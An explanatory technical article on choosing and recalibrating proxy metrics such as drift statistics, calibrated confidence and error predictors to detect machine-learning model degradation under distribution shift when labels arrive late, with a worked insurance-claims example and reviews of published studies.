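# Choosing and recalibrating proxy metrics to monitor AI model degradation under distribution shift

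## What is a proxy metric for model degradation?

A proxy metric for model degradation is a quantity that operators can measure immediately and use in place of an error rate they cannot yet measure. A machine-learning model learns a relation between inputs and answers from past data, but new cases usually come to differ from that data as customers, diseases and prices change. The model can then make more mistakes even though nobody has altered it, which engineers call degradation. Operators can detect this directly by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, called labels, but labels often arrive too late, cost too much or never arrive.

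The wait for labels varies by field. In card fraud, according to Solozobov (2026) in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a bank learns that a payment was fraudulent when the customer reports it days or weeks later. In clinical work, the outcome can take months or years. Solozobov calls this wait the blind period. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* and found that monitoring relies heavily on proxies because labels, human feedback and business results are hard to collect continuously.

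### A running example

Suppose an insurer uses a classifier, a model that assigns each case to a class, to sort 10,000 claims a week into valid and invalid. The insurer has complete labels for an earlier period, the reference window, when the classifier was right 90% of the time, which the insurer judged acceptable. Each claim's true label arrives 60 days after the decision, when an investigator closes the file, so about 86,000 decided claims have no label at any given time. If accuracy dropped to 85% today, the classifier would make 500 extra mistakes a week, or about 4,300 before the insurer received the first label for a claim decided after the drop.

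Statisticians express what the insurer wants to know as a risk, meaning an average loss. Write X for the input (the claim form), f(X) for the classifier's answer and Y for the true label. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake, and the risk at time t is the expected loss on the cases of that time:

Rₜ = E[ℓ(f(Xₜ), Yₜ)]

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, the risk is the error rate, which is 10% in the reference window. An insurer that considers paying an invalid claim worse than delaying a valid one would assign the first mistake a higher loss, and its risk could then rise while accuracy stayed the same.

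Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a change harmful when it raises the risk above its reference level by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. With a tolerance of 2 points, the insurer would want to know once the error rate passed 12%. For data that keep drifting, the paper tracks the running risk, which is the average risk since monitoring began. After 20 weeks at 10% and four weeks at 15%, the running risk is only 10.8%, within the tolerance, even though the last four weeks are well above the 12% limit. The insurer therefore has to choose which average the tolerance applies to. Here the reference quantity, which the proxy stands in for, is the error rate on the current week's claims.

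A proxy needs a rule that turns its value into an estimate of the reference quantity. The rule is a function g that takes the proxy's value this week, Zₜ, and returns the estimated risk, g(Zₜ). Suppose claims handlers can overrule the classifier, and in the reference window they overruled 6% of its answers while 10% were wrong. Adding 4 percentage points to the override rate fits those two averages, and so does multiplying it by 10/6. When handlers overrule 9% of answers, the first rule gives an error rate of 13% and the second gives 15%. The insurer can't tell which rule is right from the two averages; it would need labelled weeks in which the override rate varied.

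Even a well-fitted rule can later give wrong estimates, for example if handlers under time pressure stop overruling doubtful answers. A proxy transports to a new period if its old rule still gives unbiased estimates there. Recalibrating the proxy means refitting the rule when those estimates become biased. No proxy transports under every possible change, because unlabelled data cannot determine a model's accuracy without further assumptions. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which presents a tool for label-free estimates, therefore recommends a small labelled sample as a check when the change is severe.

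### Three ways the data can change

The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be split in two ways. One separates how common each input is, P(X), from how labels depend on inputs, P(Y|X). The other separates how common each class is, P(Y), from what the inputs of each class look like, P(X|Y). The usual names for shifts depend on which of these factors changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons. A drawn cat is still a cat, but it looks unlike anything in the training set. For the insurer, suppose the classifier is right on 92% of typed claims and 72% of handwritten ones, and one claim in ten is handwritten, which gives the familiar 90% overall. If a new group of customers raises the handwritten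 share to 35%, accuracy falls to 85%, even though what makes a claim valid hasn't changed.

In label shift, the class frequencies change while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, flu season makes flu more common without changing its symptoms. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of valid claims and 70% of invalid ones. If 20% of claims are invalid, accuracy is again 90%. If that share doubles to 40% and both kinds of claim look the same as before, accuracy drops to 85%.

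In concept shift, the relation P(Y|X) changes. Each week 500 claims concern flooded cellars, and the classifier has correctly marked them all as valid. Then new policy terms exclude cellars. The same forms arrive in the same numbers and the classifier gives the same answers, but all 500 are now wrong and accuracy is again 85%.

Label shift, like concept shift, changes P(Y|X). If invalid claims double, for example, a given form is more likely than before to belong to an invalid claim. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes the two by P(X|Y), which stays fixed under label shift and changes under concept shift. Real changes can also combine types of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that during an epidemic the disease becomes more common while mutations and partly effective drugs alter its symptoms, which breaks the assumptions of both covariate and label shift.

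The insurer cannot tell from any of these names whether its classifier got worse. If the share of invalid claims fell from 20% to 10%, accuracy would rise to 92.5%, but a sensitive test on the incoming forms would still detect a shift. With the cellar claims, by contrast, accuracy falls by 5 points even though the forms do not change at all. Naveed and colleagues draw the same distinction and found that only two of their 94 sources monitored concept shift, while many monitored the inputs or the predictions.

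### Calibrated confidence

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, and several proxies in use depend on how reliable that probability is. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, write this as P(C = 1 | S = s) = s for every s, where S is the stated confidence and C is 1 when the answer is right. Their definition applies to a particular distribution of data, so a model can be calibrated one month and not the next.

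The table groups the insurer's claims by stated confidence for one week in the reference window and one week after the policy terms changed.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right in the reference window | Right after the new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5,000 | 4,900 (98%) | 4,600 (92%) |
| 90% | 3,000 | 2,700 (90%) | 2,550 (85%) |
| 70% | 2,000 | 1,400 (70%) | 1,350 (67.5%) |
| Average: 90% | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 8,500 (85%) |

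In the reference window, the average confidence equals the accuracy. After the new terms, the average confidence is still 90% because the classifier receives the same forms and computes the same probabilities, but it is now 5 points higher than the accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is a common summary of such gaps. It is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. The ECE is 0 in the reference window and 0.05 afterwards.

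### The proxies in use

Drift statistics measure how far this week's inputs or model scores have moved from those of the reference window. According to Solozobov, the most common one in financial services is the population stability index, with values above 0.2 taken as a significant shift. Confidence proxies summarise the probabilities the model attaches to its own answers. Disagreement is the share of cases on which separately trained models give different answers. A trained error predictor is a second model that uses past labelled cases to learn where the main model tends to go wrong. An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's outputs in place of a human rater, so operators can grade free text that has no reference answer. User behaviour includes complaints, overrides and requests for manual review. These signals take days or weeks to build up, and they also change with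 staffing and the season.

A change in any of these can have several causes. Kivimäki and colleagues observe that if a model is fixed and deterministic and the software around it works, only a change in the data can cause lasting degradation. That change can be in the inputs or in how the labels relate to them. The tool that produces the proxy metric can also change. For example, the provider of an LLM judge may update it without notice, and *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes rescoring a fixed set of human-labelled items to detect this. The reference labels can change too. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) examines how this happens when clinicians treat patients whom a model flags as high-risk and so prevent the outcome it predicted.

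### Ranking, estimating and detecting

A proxy can be used to rank single cases, estimate an average, or detect a change in that average, and it can do one of these jobs well and fail at the others. The insurer might want to pick the 500 riskiest claims for a human to check today, estimate this week's error rate for its regulator, or trigger an alarm when the error rate has risen by more than 2 points.

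If accuracy in the reference window is 90%, a proxy that gives every claim a 90% chance of being handled correctly gets the average exactly right. But it cannot rank claims, and it will not move when accuracy changes. A proxy that ranks claims well can still get the average wrong, because if every claim became 5 percentage points more likely to be handled incorrectly, the order from safest to riskiest would stay the same.

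A language model's stated confidence can rank its answers usefully and still be a poor estimate of its average accuracy. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, studied a set-up in which several copies of a model answer a problem, each reports its confidence, and the most confident one speaks next. Over 23,391 answers to olympiad mathematics problems by gpt-oss-120b, confidence had an AUROC of 0.72. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Mean stated confidence was 79%, but only 52% of the answers were right.

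Jiang and colleagues then fitted a correction by isotonic regression, which maps stated confidence to observed accuracy through a step function that never decreases. On held-out answers, the ECE fell from 0.278 to 0.008 and the AUROC stayed at 0.72. Before the correction, keeping only answers with at least 70% confidence retained three quarters of them, and 59% of those were correct. After the correction, the same cut-off retained 14% of the answers, and 91% of those were correct.

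With another model, gemma-4-31B-it, the correction reduced ECE to 0.008 or less on both a mathematics and a biology benchmark, but the AUROC afterwards was only 0.53 and 0.54, so confidence matched accuracy on average but still ranked answers at close to chance. Choosing the answer with the highest raw confidence did worse than choosing a valid answer at random, by 5.6 points on one benchmark and 11.2 on the other. The correction was tested on held-out answers from the same benchmarks it was fitted on, so these results provide little evidence about whether the corrected average would hold if the inputs changed.

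In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) trained confidence estimators on ten datasets and tested them on six others, using a total of 347,496 worked answers from six models. The best method for ranking reached an AUROC of 0.672, while a different method had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.148. In preliminary runs, tuning for ranking alone often produced very poor calibration.

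LLM judges have a similar split between skill at single verdicts and skill at ranking whole systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a comparison of 48 judge set-ups in which the two could diverge. A judge's average score can also be wrong and still be good enough for an alarm. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through an example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Such a judge would pass 84% of the insurer's claim decisions when true accuracy is 90%, and 81% when it is 85%. Both figures are too low, and a 5-point fall in accuracy appears as a 3-point fall in the score. With 10,000 claims a week, though, the standard error of the score is only about 0.4 points, so the fall would be easy to detect as long as the judge's error rates held steady.

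Detection is harder because the insurer checks every week, and each check can raise a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on 52 independent weeks in which nothing has changed, has a 93% chance of raising at least one. Podkopaev and Ramdas keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level set in advance. They compute a lower bound on the current risk that holds at all times simultaneously, and raise an alarm only when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the reference risk plus the tolerance. But their procedure needs labels, so the insurer's alarm would come at least 60 days late.

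*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a trained error predictor. The predictor only has to separate cases with large errors from cases with small ones, and the monitor tracks the share of cases that the predictor marks as high-error. The paper tests this on four tabular datasets, simulating a shift by leaving certain subgroups out of the main model's training data and reintroducing them later. The predictors estimated the size of errors poorly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) below 0.3 throughout. They still caught between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases after the shift, and usually fewer than a quarter of the cases they marked were marked wrongly. The monitor's guarantee against false alarms still holds with predicted errors only if the share of all cases that are wrongly marked is no higher in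 production than in the reference data, and the insurer cannot check that until labels arrive.

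## Can a loss of accuracy be seen without labels?

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that estimating accuracy without labels requires assumptions about how the relation between inputs and labels has changed, and that no single method works for every kind of shift. The condition that Amoukou and colleagues attach to their error predictor is one such assumption.

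### The same inputs with two different accuracies

A model with only two possible inputs, a and b, and two classes, 0 and 1, is enough to show the problem. In the reference window, the classes are equally common, and b appears in 90% of class-1 cases and 30% of class-0 cases, so 60% of all inputs are b. The model predicts class 1 for b and class 0 for a. It is right on 90% of class-1 cases and 70% of class-0 cases, so its accuracy is 80%.

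Later, the share of b inputs rises to 78%, and no new labels have arrived. Under covariate shift, the probability of each class for a given input stays the same. In the reference window, 75% of b inputs belonged to class 1 and 87.5% of a inputs to class 0. The model's accuracy therefore falls to 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875 = 77.75%.

Under label shift, b still appears in 90% of class 1 and 30% of class 0, so the mix of classes must have changed. If q is the new share of class 1, then 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.78, which gives q = 0.8. Accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%.

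| Per 10,000 cases | b, class 1 (right) | b, class 0 (wrong) | a, class 0 (right) | a, class 1 (wrong) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference window | 4,500 | 1,500 | 3,500 | 500 | 80% |
| Later, covariate shift | 5,850 | 1,950 | 1,925 | 275 | 77.75% |
| Later, label shift | 7,200 | 600 | 1,400 | 800 | 86% |

With a tolerance of 2 points, an operator should raise an alarm in the first case but not in the second, where the model has improved. Both cases have 7,800 b inputs and 2,200 a inputs, so every drift statistic and every confidence score is the same in both. Collecting more unlabelled data would only help estimate the 78% share of b inputs more precisely. The operator could quickly tell the cases apart by labelling 100 b inputs, because about 75 would belong to class 1 under covariate shift and about 92 under label shift.

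Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. Because b makes up at most 90% of either class, no mix of the two classes could have raised its share to 95%, so if the operator had seen that share, they could have rejected the label shift assumption. But if the operator assumes nothing about the new P(Y|X), the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

### The identifiability theorem

A quantity is identifiable when the available information and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Garg and colleagues assume that the operator knows the exact joint distribution of inputs and labels in the reference window and the exact new distribution of inputs, which is more than any real operator knows. Even then, by their Proposition 1, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the assumptions leave just one possible P(Y|X) for the new data.

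In one direction of the proof, the new P(X) and a single P(Y|X) together determine how often each combination of input and label occurs, and therefore the error rate. For the other direction, suppose that two versions of P(Y|X) both fit everything the operator knows but differ on some inputs that do occur. A classifier can then answer 0 wherever the first version makes class 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever the first version makes it less likely. On all these inputs, the classifier is wrong more often under the first version than under the second. It therefore has two possible error rates, and the operator has no information to decide between them.

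Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier for the new data, because both require the new P(Y|X). Corollary 1 of the paper is that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. In the example above, a method that correctly returns 77.75% under covariate shift must be wrong under label shift, because it receives the same data in both cases. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this limit also applies to average thresholded confidence, the estimator they propose in the same paper.

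The theorem is about arbitrary classifiers, but for a particular classifier the two assumptions can give the same accuracy. Suppose b appeared in 80% of class 1 and 20% of class 0. The model would then be right on 80% of each class and on 80% of the examples with each input value, so its accuracy would stay at 80% under either assumption. Garg and colleagues illustrate their corollary with two bell-shaped classes, but they go too far in stating that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier. The second term of their derivation has the wrong sign, and symmetric classifiers like this one are exceptions, though the corollary still holds.

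### Importance weighting

If the operator is willing to commit to one of the two assumptions, the old labels are enough to estimate the new accuracy. The method is importance weighting: each labelled case from the reference window counts more if cases like it have become more common and less if they have become rarer. The estimated error is

new error = E_ref[w · 1{f(X) ≠ Y}]

where E_ref is the average over the reference window and 1{f(X) ≠ Y} is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The assumption determines the weight w:

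- under covariate shift, w = P_new(X) / P_ref(X)
- under label shift, w = P_new(Y) / P_ref(Y)

In the reference window, 15% of all cases were mistakes on b and 5% were mistakes on a. Under covariate shift, b has a weight of 0.78/0.60 = 1.3 and a has a weight of 0.22/0.40 = 0.55. The estimated error is 0.15 × 1.3 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 22.25%, which matches the accuracy of 77.75%. Under label shift, the weights depend on class instead. The mistakes on b are class-0 cases, which have a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the mistakes on a are class-1 cases, which have a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The estimated error is therefore 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1.6 = 14%.

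Real inputs are harder to weight because a claim form has dozens of fields, and the insurer would have to estimate how much more common each combination has become. For label shift, it needs only the new class shares, which it can work out from the model's predictions, as it did with the equation for q. This requires the classes' input distributions to be linearly independent, which for two classes means that the distributions differ. If b were equally common in both classes, the insurer could not work out the class mix from its share.

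Large weights also make the estimate noisy. Suppose a type of claim grew from 1% of cases to 30%, and the insurer had 1,000 labelled cases from the reference window. About ten of them would be of this type, each with a weight of 30, so ten old labels would determine about 30% of the estimate.

### Inputs outside the old range

The covariate formula fails when new inputs had no chance of occurring in the reference window. Suppose a third input, c, now makes up 10% of cases, while a and b keep their old proportions among the rest. The weight for c would be 10% divided by zero. The model is right on 80% of the a and b cases, so they contribute 72 percentage points to its accuracy, and c could contribute between 0 and 10. The insurer can conclude only that accuracy lies between 72% and 82%.

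A program that applied the formula without checking for this would report an error of 18%, and so an accuracy of 82%. This is the highest accuracy possible, because no reference case represents c, so the sum includes no mistakes on it. Rescaling the weights to average 1 gives an accuracy of 80%, but this assumes that the model is as accurate on c as it is on the other inputs overall.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), does not apply to inputs that could not occur in the reference data, because P(Y|X) has no definite value there. Chen and Xia instead compare each new input with nearby old ones, which they pair by optimal transport, a method of matching two distributions at the lowest total distance. The resulting measure is well defined, but estimating it requires labels from both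 periods.

A similar problem arises when inputs from the two periods barely overlap. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) presents a monitor that uses labels to separate changes in P(X) from changes in P(Y|X). It measures the change in P(X) by how well a classifier can tell old inputs from new ones, on a scale from 0 to ln 2 (about 0.69). The measured change in P(Y|X) can't exceed ln 2 minus this value, so it is close to zero when the two periods are almost completely separable, even if the relation between inputs and labels has changed entirely. Once the measured change in P(X) passes 90% of its maximum, the monitor reports that the periods are incomparable, so that nobody mistakes the small value for P(Y|X) for evidence that the relation is unchanged.

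### When the inputs do not change at all

If concept shift leaves P(X) unchanged, the distribution of any fixed calculation T(X) on the inputs is also unchanged, whatever has happened to the labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) makes this argument about unsupervised monitoring in general. The argument covers the model's confidence, the disagreement between fixed models, the output of a fixed error predictor and the scores of an unchanged LLM judge that sees only the input and the model's answer. Combining several of these does not help detect the shift, because the combination is also a fixed calculation on X.

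Signals from people can reveal a loss of accuracy that the inputs don't show. A claims handler who has read the new policy terms may overrule the classifier on flooded cellars, so the override rate can rise even though the forms look the same. The insurer could also record more about each claim. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute changes in P(Y|X) in tabular data to missing variables. If the monitor read the version number of the policy terms, it would immediately detect the new terms as a change in the inputs. But the earlier data would contain no claims with that version number, so the insurer would get an alarm without an estimate of accuracy.

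Solozobov tested the limit on card fraud in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, using a public dataset of 590,540 transactions over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple classifier on the first 30 days and divided the rest into five monitoring windows. He altered these windows in three ways, making each change larger from one window to the next. The proxies were drift in the model's scores, drift in its input features and the uncertainty of its predictions. A composite score combined them with the age and completeness of the labels. A change counted as detected if the altered window's composite score was more than 0.05 below that of the same window unaltered.

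The table includes F1, which combines the share of frauds that the model catches with the share of its fraud alerts that are right.

| Injected change | Features | Labels | F1 in the last window | Windows detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | Original | 0.142 | – |
| Covariate | Noise added to three features | Original | 0.123 | 5 of 5 |
| Mixed | Noise added to three features | 3% to 30% flipped | 0.041 | 5 of 5 |
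| Concept | Original | Growing share of frauds relabelled as legitimate | 0.008 | 0 of 5 |

In the concept scenario, relabelling cut the fraud rate to 0.2% in the last window, and F1 fell almost to zero. The composite score was 0.294, the same as without any injected change. This result confirms the theorem by construction, because Solozobov left the features alone and proxies computed from them could not change, however many windows were tested. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how often fraud changes in this way. The relabelling also changed the share of fraud, so the scenario does not test concept shift alone, but the proxies would have missed any change confined to the labels.

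The perfect detection rates also need careful interpretation, because an operator has no unaltered copy of the current window to compare with. In the first covariate window, the monitor detected injected noise that had not made the model worse, since F1 was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it.

Solozobov's label-free study repeated the exercise on 1.37 million loans from 2008 to 2018. It added the same feature noise in the covariate and mixed scenarios, and in the mixed scenario it also flipped up to 20% of the default labels. Every proxy had identical values in both scenarios in all ten monitored years, so the proxies had responded only to the feature noise.

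### Do real concept shifts also disturb the inputs?

Defenders of label-free monitoring can reply that the relation between inputs and labels, P(Y|X), seldom changes while the inputs stay exactly the same. A new kind of fraud, for example, may involve different amounts or different shops. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) relies on this in proposing to track P(Y|X) indirectly through margin density, the share of cases that fall in the region where the classifier is uncertain.

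In a test on synthetic data, Sethi and Kantardzic moved the inputs by the same distance either towards the classifier's decision boundary or away from it. Moving them towards it raised the error by 5 points and changed the margin density by 0.42. Moving them away left the error unchanged and changed the margin density by 0.04. But when all features moved at once and the cases landed far from the boundary, the error rose by 50 points while the margin density changed by 0.05. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such drastic changes rare. Solozobov objects that fraudsters can craft transactions that fit the pattern the classifier already accepts, in which case the margin density would not change.

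Some evidence supports the reply. Oda analysed INSECTS, a benchmark stream of sensor readings from flying insects with five documented changes, and found that both the inputs and P(Y|X) had changed in all five. But this is a small sample from one controlled set-up, and the experimenters produced the changes by varying the temperature, which affects how insects fly and therefore the readings. On two synthetic streams in which only P(Y|X) changed, a detector that used only the inputs missed every change.

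Larger studies show that changes in P(Y|X) are common, but not how often they occur while P(X) stays fixed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common type. Zeng and colleagues compared 7,650 pairs of training and target populations from US states and split each model's loss of performance into a part due to changes in P(X) and a part due to changes in P(Y|X). *Drift Happens* (2026) states that the types of shift rarely occur in isolation, but gives no frequency. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses simulated data to show that a change in how the label arises can lower accuracy while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. How often this happens to deployed models remains an open question.

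Even if the inputs almost always shifted, an operator would get an alarm but no estimate of accuracy. The share of b rose from 60% to 78% under both assumptions in the example, and the loan proxies had the same values whether or not Solozobov had flipped any labels. Measuring a change in P(Y|X) requires labels, so late labels delay the measurement. In Oda's experiments, the monitor detected such a change after 1,300 cases when labels arrived immediately, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late.

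## Does a change in the data mean the model is getting worse?

Drift statistics measure only how much the mix of cases has changed, not how accurate the model is on the cases that have become more common. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that operators who monitor drift instead of errors assume that it indicates a possible loss of performance.

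### Three ways to measure drift

The population stability index (PSI) divides cases into bins, such as ranges of the model's score or of an input field. If bin j held a share pⱼ of cases in the reference window and holds a share qⱼ now, then

PSI = Σⱼ (qⱼ − pⱼ) · ln(qⱼ / pⱼ)

A bin whose share has not changed adds nothing to PSI, and any other bin adds a positive amount, so PSI is 0 for identical distributions. It has no upper limit. If a bin is empty in one period, the logarithm is undefined, so practitioners merge bins or drop the term.

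The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test suits ordered values such as claim amounts. It compares the share of claims at or below each amount in the two periods, and the KS statistic is the largest difference. With 10,000 claims in each period, a difference of about 2 percentage points is significant at the 5% level.

Operators can also train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and test it on cases it has not seen. An AUROC well above 0.5 is evidence of drift. This works because drift is present exactly when the data and the time of collection are statistically dependent (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*). The classifier can detect new combinations of field values even if each field on its own looks unchanged.

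### Where the threshold of 0.2 comes from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 required no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 called for investigation, and a higher value could mean rebuilding the model. Lewis did not relate these numbers to sample size or to a defined size of shift. Other sources use 0.2 instead of 0.25. *Metric Hub* (2026), which describes a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, lists 0.2 as a rule of thumb. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* also uses 0.2, but advises users to consider changing it depending on how well it corresponds to their model's performance.

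A fixed threshold also doesn't account for chance. Two random samples from the same population differ a little, so PSI is above zero even without drift. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) gives the distribution of PSI when there is no drift. With r bins, n reference cases and m new ones, its average is about (r − 1)(1/n + 1/m). For ten bins, 50 new cases and a very large reference sample, that is 0.18, close to the alarm threshold. Minitab's documentation states that PSI tends to increase with sample size, but the part due to chance shrinks as the samples grow.

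Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured these false alarms on a public income dataset with 14 features by drawing 30 daily batches from the reference data itself. With a threshold of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, on 12 days with batches of 150, and on none with batches of 300. Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows, reduced the KS test's false alarms. But the detailed results do not support this, because they list the same number of false alarms with and without the correction.

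In simulations with ten equal bins and the stricter threshold of 0.25, Potgieter and colleagues found that PSI exceeded the threshold in 24% of samples of 50 cases when there was no shift. When a real shift gave a true PSI of 0.1, PSI exceeded the threshold in only 0.03% of samples of 500. Large samples give an accurate estimate of a PSI of 0.1, but whether such a shift warrants an alarm depends on how it affects the model's performance.

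### The same drift with better or worse accuracy

Suppose a model's scores fall into three bands. Accuracy within each band stays the same, but some cases move from the high band to the low one.

| Score band | Accuracy | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 60% | 50% | 0.0182 |
| Middle | 85% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Low | 60% | 10% | 20% | 0.0693 |

PSI is only about 0.09, which counts as little change under the usual rule. Yet accuracy falls from 88.5% to 85%, well beyond a tolerance of 2 points. A classifier given only the bands could distinguish old cases from new ones with an AUROC of at most 0.565, below the alarm threshold of 0.6 that Singh uses. If the shares moved from the new values to the old ones instead, PSI would be the same, but accuracy would rise by 3.5 points.

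A large drift can also leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose the share of claims filed through an app rises from 20% to 80%, the classifier does not use the filing method as an input, and app claims are otherwise like the rest. The PSI for filing method is 1.66, more than eight times the usual threshold, but the classifier's error rate stays the same.

The formulas show why drift and harm come apart. If eⱼ is the error rate in band j and does not change, the overall error rate changes by

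Σⱼ (qⱼ − pⱼ) · eⱼ

PSI multiplies the same differences by ln(qⱼ / pⱼ), which depends on how much a band grew or shrank, not on how often the model is wrong there. A test that responds only to harmful shifts therefore needs information about the model's errors.

Potgieter and colleagues propose setting a limit on how far any category's share may move. They prove a bound for a bank's average default rate that also applies to error rates. If no band's share moves by more than 10 percentage points, the error rate in this example can change by at most 0.10 × (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.40), or 6 percentage points. The actual change is 3.5 points. An operator who trusts each band's old error rate can also calculate the new average directly, without PSI.

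Replacing the fixed threshold with a significance test does not solve the problem. In Ba's version, the threshold depends on the number of cases and bins. With 10,000 cases in each period and three bands, it falls to 0.0012. Moving 1.1% of cases from the high band to the low one would be enough to cross it, even though accuracy would drop by only 0.4 points.

### Experiments that compare drift with performance

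*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) studied a classifier that predicted 14 findings from chest X-rays, using 239,235 images that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020. To detect drift, the study compared samples of 500 images from different months, using both a compressed version of each image and the classifier's outputs. This method detected the shift caused by COVID-19 after some delay, but the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed.

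This AUROC is an incomplete measure of harm. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the score did not measure how well the classifier handled the new disease. Averaging also hid some changes. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from particular hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for single findings were more sensitive.

The detector's sensitivity also varied for reasons unrelated to harm. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30% to trigger one. With samples of 500 images, increases in male patients of up to 50% did not trigger an alarm, but a 40% increase did with samples of 4,000.

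In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) separated drift from harm more directly. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast, and monitored two classifiers. One alarm tracked each network's internal representation, the 1,024 numbers it computes just before its final layer. Another tracked five of each network's outputs. The representation alarm went off in 97% of trials and the output alarm in 52%.

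Badea and colleagues then changed the representation only in directions that the final layer ignores. All 18 outputs stayed the same to within 10⁻¹³, so the predictions could not have become worse. The representation alarm still went off in all six trials, but the output alarm never did. Two networks with other architectures gave the same result.

They also tested whether the size of the drift predicts the size of the harm, measured as the rise in the Brier score (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome). For each drift signal, they fitted a line to predict this rise using one classifier and nine of the ten types of alteration, then tested it on the other classifier and the remaining type. The change in the average output probability predicted the rise with a mean error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for always guessing the average rise. Drift in the representation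 predicted the rise no better than guessing the average.

The result was reversed for loss of AUROC. Compared with guessing the average loss, the best representation signal reduced prediction error by 43%, while the average output probability increased it by 63%. An operator therefore must decide which kind of harm matters before choosing a drift signal. These numbers may not apply to hospitals, because all the alterations were artificial and both classifiers fell short of the study's preset quality standard.

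Benchmarks that score only detection cannot show whether a change in the data makes a model worse. Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real data streams, but they scored each one on whether it found a change they had injected, so a detector got full credit even if the change did not harm the model's performance.

### Population changes and broken data

A field can drift because the population has changed or because the software now records the same population differently. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks everybody's credit for marketing, every customer gains an enquiry and appears riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. The population stability index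 (PSI) cannot distinguish this from a real change in customers.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show that mistaking a data fault for a real change in users can make a performance estimate less accurate than assuming that performance hasn't changed. They studied a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. When they increased the share of less active users, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 with an error of 0.01. When they instead simulated a database fault that set half the users' recorded activity to zero, the error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming that F1 had not changed. Importance weighting treated the users with false zeros as inactive, and inactive users cancel more often.

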